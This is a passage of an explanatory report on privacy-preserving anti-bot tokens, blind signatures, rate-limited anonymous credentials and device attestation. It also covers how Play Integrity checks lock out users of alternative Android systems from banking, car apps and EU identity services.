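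Apple built its Private Access Tokens on this design and presented them to developers in *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens* (2022). When someone opens a participating website on an iPhone, the exchange goes like this:

1. The website sends a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. The phone picks a random number for the token, disguises ("blinds") it, and sends the disguised number to Apple, which is the attester.
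3. Apple checks the certificates in the phone's Secure Enclave and confirms that the owner's iCloud account is in good standing. It can also limit how many tokens one device requests.
4. The issuer, a separate company such as Fastly, signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
5. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and the signature together form the token.
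6. The phone sends the token to the website, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

Each party sees only part of the exchange.

| Party | What it can see | What it shouldn't be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | The device, the account and the time of the request | Which website the token is for |
| Issuer | A disguised number from a device that Apple has approved | Which device asked |
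| Website | A valid token, the issuer's name and the visitor's internet address | The device or the account |

The token shows only that the device passed the attester's check. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that Privacy Pass works the same way whatever the attester checks, so a token is only as meaningful as that check. Here the attester checks the hardware and an account, and a phone farm could pass with genuine iPhones and accounts in good standing. The main benefit for honest users is convenience. At launch, Tatoris and Guerreiro forecast in *Private Access Tokens* that the tokens would remove nearly all the CAPTCHAs Cloudflare showed to people with supported devices.

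### Signing a number without seeing it

The disguise in steps 2 to 5 relies on blind signatures. In a toy example, an RSA key has a public part, *N* = 33 and *e* = 3, and a secret part, *d* = 7. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 and dividing by 33 again. The remainder should be the original number.

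Suppose the user wants a signature on the message 5 and picks 2 as the random blinding factor.

1. The user computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer computes 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28, and sends back 28.
3. The user divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14.
4. The website computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The signature is valid.

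The division works because the issuer's calculation undoes the cubing. Raising 5 × 2³ to the power 7 gives 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves a remainder of 2. The user therefore receives twice the signature on 5 and can divide by 2 to recover the signature.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. Even if the website later hands over the 5 and the 14, the issuer can't link them to this request, because a message of 13 with a blinding factor of 4 would also have produced 7 (13 × 4³ = 832, which leaves a remainder of 7). If users choose their blinding factors at random, both explanations are equally likely. Real systems use a far larger *N*, typically 2,048 bits long, and a random 32-byte message, according to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025).

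### When can someone still connect the visits?

Blinding prevents anyone from matching a token to the request that produced it, even if the website and the issuer compare records. But Apple still knows which device asked for a token, and in some versions of Privacy Pass the issuer learns which website the token is for, so together they could work out which device visited which website. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) therefore warns that Private Access Tokens protect privacy only if the issuer doesn't collude with the party that vouches for the device.

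The crowd also has to be large. If an issuer signs 10,000 tokens in the minute before a visit, the visitor could be using any of 10,000 devices, but if it signs only one, the timing is enough to identify the device. A dishonest issuer could also shrink the crowd by signing each person's tokens with a different key. Davidson and colleagues warn that a website could use such keys to link one person's visits.

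The protocol does not hide the visitor's internet address, and Fastly's *Private Access Tokens* suggests hiding it with a privacy proxy such as Apple's iCloud Private Relay. Cookies and logins can also link visits. Someone who uses a token to open an account can still expect the platform to connect everything they do with that account. The token prevents the platform from using the check itself to link that account to others on the same phone, and a per-device limit requires that link.

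### Can a platform limit phones it can't recognise?

With ordinary tokens, a website can't count how many come from each device. The attester knows the device and can limit how many tokens it gets, but doesn't know where the owner uses them. If Apple gave each phone ten tokens a day and opening an account used one, a farm operator could use all ten on the same platform and open 3,650 accounts a year. If the phone cost $60, that would add less than 2 cents to the cost of each account. Yet ten tokens would be too few for an honest person who visited a dozen protected websites in a day.

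Cloudflare describes two newer kinds of credential that come closer to enforcing a real per-device limit. Both use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

With Anonymous Rate-limited Credentials (ARC), the phone contacts the issuer once and receives a credential that lets it make a limited number of tokens for each website, such as three. Nobody can link these tokens to one another or to the phone's tokens on other websites, so a platform could allow three sign-ups per phone without knowing which phone it was. The limit lasts only as long as the credential, though. If the issuer renewed it every month, a phone could open 108 accounts in three years, as with the monthly reset described earlier.

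Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) keep a hidden balance inside the credential. The phone proves that enough credit remains, and the website returns a new credential with a lower balance, without seeing the balance itself. If the website detects abuse, it can cut the user off by not returning a credential, which ARC alone can't do. However, the phone has to finish one request before starting the next, and each proof takes 1,867 bytes, compared with 288 for ARC. Both schemes currently require the issuer and the website to hold the same secret key, which makes them hard to use between unrelated companies.

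Neither scheme helps a platform find the rest of a farm after it discovers one fake account. Investigators can now look for other accounts with the same device fingerprint, but unlinkable tokens don't let them connect accounts this way. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft that Rescorla and Barnes submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies the same technology to AI agents. It acknowledges that controls that depend on knowing the abuser's identity can't work with anonymous authentication, and it lists blocklists and audits of a bot's behaviour among the things it doesn't support.

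A larger project, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), would tie the limit to things other than hardware. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are developing it, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. As Mozilla describes it, a website where someone already has a subscription, a verified phone number or an established account gives their browser an anonymous endorsement. The browser exchanges it at another site for a credential similar to ACT. The second site can tell that the endorsement came from a source on its list, but not which one, since that would reveal something about the sites the person had visited. An AI agent could carry its owner's credentials and share the owner's limit.

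Hiding the source of an endorsement creates a weakness that farms could exploit. A site that can't tell a strong endorsement from a weak one has to give both the same initial access, and Mozilla acknowledges that this access must be set for the weakest source. If a site accepted both a $60 phone and a phone number that costs 10 cents to verify, farms would use the number. Mozilla suggests that sites could adjust each visitor's access later based on behaviour, and could collect encrypted statistics showing which sources produce the most abuse. The design is still a sketch, and Mozilla says it needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

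Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes the trade-off as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". It also warns that a system built to prove one fact anonymously can be used to demand proof of others. A website that accepts proof of a solved CAPTCHA today could later ask for proof of approved hardware or an Apple account.

### Identity documents and personhood credentials

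Counting devices is a substitute for counting people. A platform could try to count people directly by asking each new user for a photo of an identity document or for a personhood credential. To get a credential, a person proves once to an issuer that they are a real individual who doesn't already have one. They can then show websites that they hold a credential without giving their name.

| Check | What the platform receives | What it can limit |
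|---|---|---|
| Device fingerprint | Dozens of device traits | Accounts per device, with errors |
| Attestation and a stored record | Facts about the device and a few lasting bits | Accounts per phone |
| Rate-limited token | Proof that the phone is under its limit | Accounts per phone, until the credential renews |
| Identity document | Usually a name, date of birth and photo | Accounts per person |
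| Personhood credential | Proof that the holder is a distinct person | Accounts per person |

An identity check reveals the most by far, and a breach could expose details that people can't change. It is harder to get around by buying equipment, though. A lone operator with 1,000 phones can open 3,000 accounts under a limit of three per phone, but only three under a limit of three per person. To open more, the operator would have to steal identities or pay people for theirs, much as account farms already pay workers to sign up.

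A personhood credential would impose the same limit while revealing much less to the platform. But someone still has to examine each applicant and keep enough of a record to refuse a second credential. The EU's age-verification app similarly aims to let people prove their age without handing over an identity document.

PACT could combine the two approaches. TechSpot describes sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" issuing anonymous tokens that people can use elsewhere. A bank that had already checked a customer's passport could issue such tokens without sharing the passport details. Platforms that accepted them would rely on the bank's check and on its customers not selling their tokens.

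## Who is shut out by device checks?

Device checks most clearly shut out people whose phones run a version of Android that Google hasn't certified. In 2026 some of them lost access to a bank's payment feature, and others to a carmaker's app. People with an old smartphone, or none, can get through only where a service offers another way to do so. Anonymous tokens don't help people whose phones can't pass the check needed to get one.

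### Which groups, and how many people?

GrapheneOS, LineageOS and /e/OS are independent versions of Android built on its public source code, and GrapheneOS is hardened for privacy and security. Google has not certified them, so they cannot get Play Integrity's default "device" verdict. GrapheneOS passes only the basic level.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people these checks turn away. The nearest figures are Google's estimates that its stricter 2025 verdicts would fail 0.4% of device-level results and 14.5% of strong ones that used to pass. At those rates, a platform with 950,000 honest sign-ups that all used to pass would see 3,800 new failures at the device level and about 138,000 at the strong level. These are percentages of verdicts, not people, and tampered and old phones are counted together. Still, they suggest that a platform requiring the strong level would shut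 out far more owners of ageing phones than users of independent operating systems.

| Group | What they fail | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| GrapheneOS, LineageOS and /e/OS users | Play Integrity's device and strong levels | Services that use another check or none |
| Owners of phones without recent updates | The strong level on Android 13 or later | Services that ask only for the device level |
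| Linux desktop users | Checks that need a phone | A supported phone, or a puzzle where the site offers one |
| People without a smartphone | Any check that runs in an app | Puzzles, or a separate security device |
| People who share a phone | Limits on accounts per phone | Further proof once the phone reaches its limit |
| People who rely on assistive software | Puzzles, and checks that reject modified software | An alternative that suits their disability |

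Denmark's MitID and Norway's BankID, two national login systems, work only with Android or iOS unless the user has a physical authenticator, according to commenters cited in Biometric Update's *EU Age Verification app integrity checks won't depend on Google, Apple*. Someone with a Linux phone or no phone can therefore still log in with an authenticator.

### Payments, cars and identity documents

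*Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects customer reports that, since mid-October 2026, the bank's Android app has intermittently blocked Wero payments on GrapheneOS and similar systems. One user could still open the app and see their accounts but could not pay with Wero. Wero is due to replace iDEAL, a common way to pay in Dutch online shops, by the end of 2027.

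The bank sent nearly identical replies to customers who complained. It wrote that alternative operating systems bypass or replace the standard security checks of mainstream ones, so it can't guarantee that transactions are secure. It said it is looking into supporting such systems but won't commit to it. The European Payments Initiative (EPI), which runs Wero, acknowledged that its focus on the most widely used platforms may exclude people who don't use mobile banking or who prefer other systems. These replies are known only from copies that users posted. Other users say they can make Wero payments on GrapheneOS through the apps of two other banks, Triodos and N26. If they are right, Wero doesn't require the check at every bank.

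Drivers with GrapheneOS, LineageOS or /e/OS can't use Volkswagen's app to check the remaining range of a car they have already paid for, book a service, or control charging and air conditioning, according to a heise online report quoted by Holwerda (2026) in *Volkswagen blocks custom Android ROM users from VW application*. Volkswagen's support staff said the app "relies on security-relevant system components and certified Android standards", according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). GrapheneOS asked owners to give the app one-star reviews, according to Antipov (2026) in *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту*. In July, Volkswagen told heise online that it was looking into the matter but that users should not expect access to be restored quickly.

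Governments have adopted similar checks. The Android app for the EU's Digital Identity Wallet enforces Play Integrity, according to Consumer Rights Wiki. In February 2025 users asked its developers to remove the requirement because it kept people with independent systems, unlocked phones and older devices from their digital documents. In an article quoted by Holwerda (2026) in *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple*, Danny Lämmerhirt of Waag, a Dutch research organisation, argues that building these services into public infrastructure could make society dependent on private companies.

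The official concern is theft of the keys behind a digital identity. Germany's wallet documentation, which Tsai quotes, requires confirmation that an identity is tied to keys whose protection can withstand attackers of a given strength. This requirement concerns the keys and doesn't by itself mean that Google has to judge the whole phone.

### From Web Environment Integrity to the QR code

Apps have long been able to ask for attestation, but websites mostly haven't. Google's 2023 Web Environment Integrity proposal would have let sites check a visitor's browser. In an article for the digital-rights group EFF, Doctorow argues that a site could then have refused to serve anyone until they turned off their ad blocker. He points out that people with photosensitive epilepsy or trouble reading low-contrast text use similar add-ons to make pages safe and legible. The proposal's creators replied that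 they only wanted websites to have what apps already had. Google had abandoned the idea by early November 2023, about three months after it became public.

The argument returned in May 2026 over Google's QR-code challenge, which moves a website's check to a phone. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) concluded that a GrapheneOS phone would fail by default because it comes without Google Play Services, Google's background software. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* raised the same problem for /e/OS and LineageOS. /e/OS includes microG, which imitates Play Services, but it isn't clear whether the challenge accepts it.

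In *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, GrapheneOS's developers write that the challenge currently works on GrapheneOS if the user installs Google Play, which runs there as an ordinary app without special privileges. They are more worried about computers, because someone on Windows, Linux or OpenBSD may have to scan the code with an iPhone or a certified Android phone. A website can therefore in effect require approved hardware from people whose computers have none.

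Google's support page still describes the feature as a preview and offers "visual and audio challenges" as alternatives. While these remain available, a visitor without a suitable phone can get in by solving a puzzle. Critics fear that Google will later drop the puzzles, which the support page neither announces nor rules out. A deafblind visitor might be unable to use either kind of puzzle, and a blind visitor could struggle to point a camera at the code.

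### The EU's age-verification app

The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* lists seven countries that are piloting the EU's age-verification app during 2026. The Commission wants the app to be available to citizens by the end of the year (*Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026). If websites come to rely on it, adults whose phones can't run it could lose access to a good part of the web.

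The dispute began in July 2025, when readers noticed that the project's published plans included checks by Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest. The opening post of *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* urged the developers to drop the plan, arguing that it would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. Neowin's *EU's new age verification app faces criticism over Google dependence* reported that others pointed to Yivi, a Dutch age-verification app that works without Play Integrity. Scytales, which is developing the EU app, replied that Play Integrity was only one of several ways to verify a device and that the app would probably also support Android's own key attestation.

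A year later, one of the project's maintainers wrote that hardware-bound attestation was "a requirement of this project, not an implementation detail", according to Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation*. Critics took this to mean that only approved phones would work, but Linuxiac points out that an app can store its keys in protected hardware without any server approving the phone's operating system. A GrapheneOS phone has such hardware, so this requirement alone wouldn't exclude it.

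The European Commission's *Threat Model* gave the official explanation in August 2026 and is more lenient than the maintainer's earlier remark. Apps have to use protected hardware whenever the phone has it, but older phones without it can still take part. The Commission judged that excluding them would be worse than the risk of someone copying a proof, since each proof states only an age and expires within three months.

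One passage in the document gives Play Integrity only as an example of a suitable check, but a later list of mandatory duties for whoever runs a national app includes setting up Play Integrity and App Attest and detecting rooted or jailbroken phones. Whether GrapheneOS and LineageOS users are shut out may therefore differ between countries. People who compile the app themselves face another obstacle, because issuers may give proofs only to apps on a list that the Commission maintains. The project offers no native app for Linux desktops, but Linux users can scan a website's code with a supported phone.

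### Does certification measure security?

GrapheneOS objects to these checks partly on economic grounds. It says Google decides which Android phones count as certified, and certification comes with conditions such as installing Chrome. Once banks and governments require a certified phone, anyone who moves to another system loses those services, so few people move. The project expects this to increasingly lock out competing hardware and operating systems and leave Apple and Google in control.

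On security, GrapheneOS's developers object that the check rejects their system, which they consider much safer than any certified phone, while accepting phones that have had no security updates for ten years. Google's documentation supports much of this, since only the strong level requires recent updates, and GrapheneOS can't reach that level however recent its own are. The developers' argument doesn't depend on GrapheneOS being safer than every certified phone. If the aim is to keep out insecure phones, a fully updated system with a locked start-up process shouldn't fail a test that a neglected one passes.

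Services reply that they need a baseline they can enforce. A-SIT Plus, which develops attestation software, explains that an attacker can alter an app to remove its security checks, but can't remove a check that the service's server makes against signed hardware evidence. Its documentation treats bot farms and mass use of emulators as a separate threat. The European Commission similarly argues that someone paid to verify their age for others can supply just one phone per verification, because issuers give proofs only to a genuine app on a real phone.

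This is a good argument for requiring some hardware evidence, but a much weaker one for requiring Google's certification, which also depends on a commercial licence. Certification's practical advantage is that a bank accepting only certified phones doesn't have to examine dozens of independent systems itself, follow their updates, or explain to a regulator why it trusted one that later failed.

### Accepting other systems' keys

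GrapheneOS proposes that services use Android's own key attestation instead, and accept GrapheneOS's signing keys alongside those of ordinary phone makers. The attestation's start-up result lists GrapheneOS as "self-signed" and includes a fingerprint of the key that signed it. The service compares this fingerprint with those in GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, which covers 21 models, all Google Pixels. A match shows that the phone runs the real GrapheneOS.

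EPI told a customer that key attestation isn't enough because it can prove that a key is in protected hardware, but not that the app or the operating system is unmodified. Android's documentation contradicts this, since an attestation also reports the start-up result and, on a system the service trusts, the app's identity. EPI would have a stronger argument if it said that Play Integrity provides signals that GrapheneOS's method doesn't, such as where the user got the app and how active the phone has been.

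Accepting GrapheneOS's keys would also help only some of the people affected. The forum commenter Retr0id notes that it does nothing for other independent systems or for GrapheneOS on an unsupported phone, and that attestation on a Pixel still ends in Google's certificate chain. Each system would have to be added separately, and somebody would have to decide which ones deserve it. A planned range of Motorola phones should make GrapheneOS available to more people. GrapheneOS also opposes Unified Attestation, a scheme from several European companies, because it expects the scheme to lock people out in the same way.

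An account platform that accepted GrapheneOS through key attestation alone would also need another way to limit accounts on those phones, because Google provides its record of a phone's past use through Play Integrity. A bank needs such a limit less because it already checks each customer's identity. The middle option therefore suits banks and government apps better than social networks.

### What has the law said?

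No court or competition authority seems to have ruled on whether requiring attestation is lawful. GrapheneOS calls Play Integrity illegal, and notes that authorities in South Korea and elsewhere have found some of Google's licensing rules for phone makers unlawful. Google has also lost three federal antitrust cases in the United States, which EFF says concerned search, app sales and advertising. These findings make a legal challenge to attestation more plausible, but they don't settle whether a bank may refuse an uncertified phone.

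In November 2026, GrapheneOS said it wanted to talk to the US Department of Justice, according to *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026). GrapheneOS alleges that Google questioned phone makers about working with the project and threatened their licences for Google's apps. If investigators confirmed this, the case would be about pressure on manufacturers, with attestation as one part of it.

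Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required online shops and consumer banking to be usable by people with disabilities. A blind customer who couldn't complete a QR scan and had no workable alternative might have a claim under the Act. Someone who chose LineageOS for privacy wouldn't, unless they needed it because of a disability.

### Do farms bear less of the burden?

Farm operators and excluded users can both buy certified phones, but the operator pays less per account. If a phone costs $60 and can hold at most three accounts, the farm pays $20 per account, while a GrapheneOS user who buys a second phone to open one account pays $60. In general, with a limit of n accounts per phone, the user pays n times as much per account as the farm. The operator also expects to earn the money back.

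A strict limit can cost a large farm more than it costs all the excluded users together. At $60 each, the nearly 192,000 phones needed for the 575,000 accounts that Meta traced mostly to Pakistan would cost about $11.5 million. If a platform had 100 million users and its check shut out one in a thousand, a rate used here only as an illustration, replacing the excluded users' phones at the same price would cost $6 million.

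In the earlier example of 1,000,000 sign-ups, of which 5% are fake, attestation without a limit that passes 98% of honest users turns away 19,000 of them. If half the fakes come from scripts, it also stops 25,000 fakes, so 43% of the sign-ups it blocks are honest. If all the fakes come from phone farms, it blocks only honest users.

Giving excluded users another route reduces the harm, but the route has to require something that farms can't buy cheaply. If a platform let people without an approved phone complete a ten-minute manual check, an honest person would do it once. A farm opening 3,000 accounts would need 500 hours of labour. At $2 an hour, that is $1,000, or 33 cents per account instead of $20. A physical authenticator or an identity check would be harder to pass in bulk, but users would have to buy the authenticator, and the identity check would take away the privacy that many of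 them chose their phones to protect.
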